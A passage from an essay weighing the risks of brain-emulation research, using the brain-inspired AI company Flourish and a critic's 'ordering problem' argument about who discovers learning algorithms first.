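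Flourish is the kind of company the ordering problem predicts. It is studying the cortex and hippocampus, which are part of the brain's learning machinery, and the published descriptions include nothing about copying human drives. The critic says a second group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding. These companies make it more likely that someone would use whatever an emulation project discovered.

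The case against emulation research is weaker if Flourish would soon find a learning algorithm anyway, because a separate emulation project would then be responsible for only a small part of the harm. The critic accepts that racing to complete an emulation could become worthwhile once another group had found the dangerous algorithms. Until then, the critic expects further research to help companies like Flourish find them sooner.

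So far, though, Flourish is evidence only of interest in transfer. bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026) reports that the company admits it has no results to show yet. Its founder, Thomas Reardon, who previously led neural interface work at Meta, wants to build a synthetic brain that runs on 50 watts or less. РБК-Україна repeats a claim that a network based on the fruit fly was ten times as efficient as a transformer, but doesn't say what task the comparison used or whether it measured energy, data or something else. A system that kept learning after release, and did so better than ordinary AI because of something Flourish had found in the cortex, would be much stronger evidence for the critic's argument than the size of the investment.
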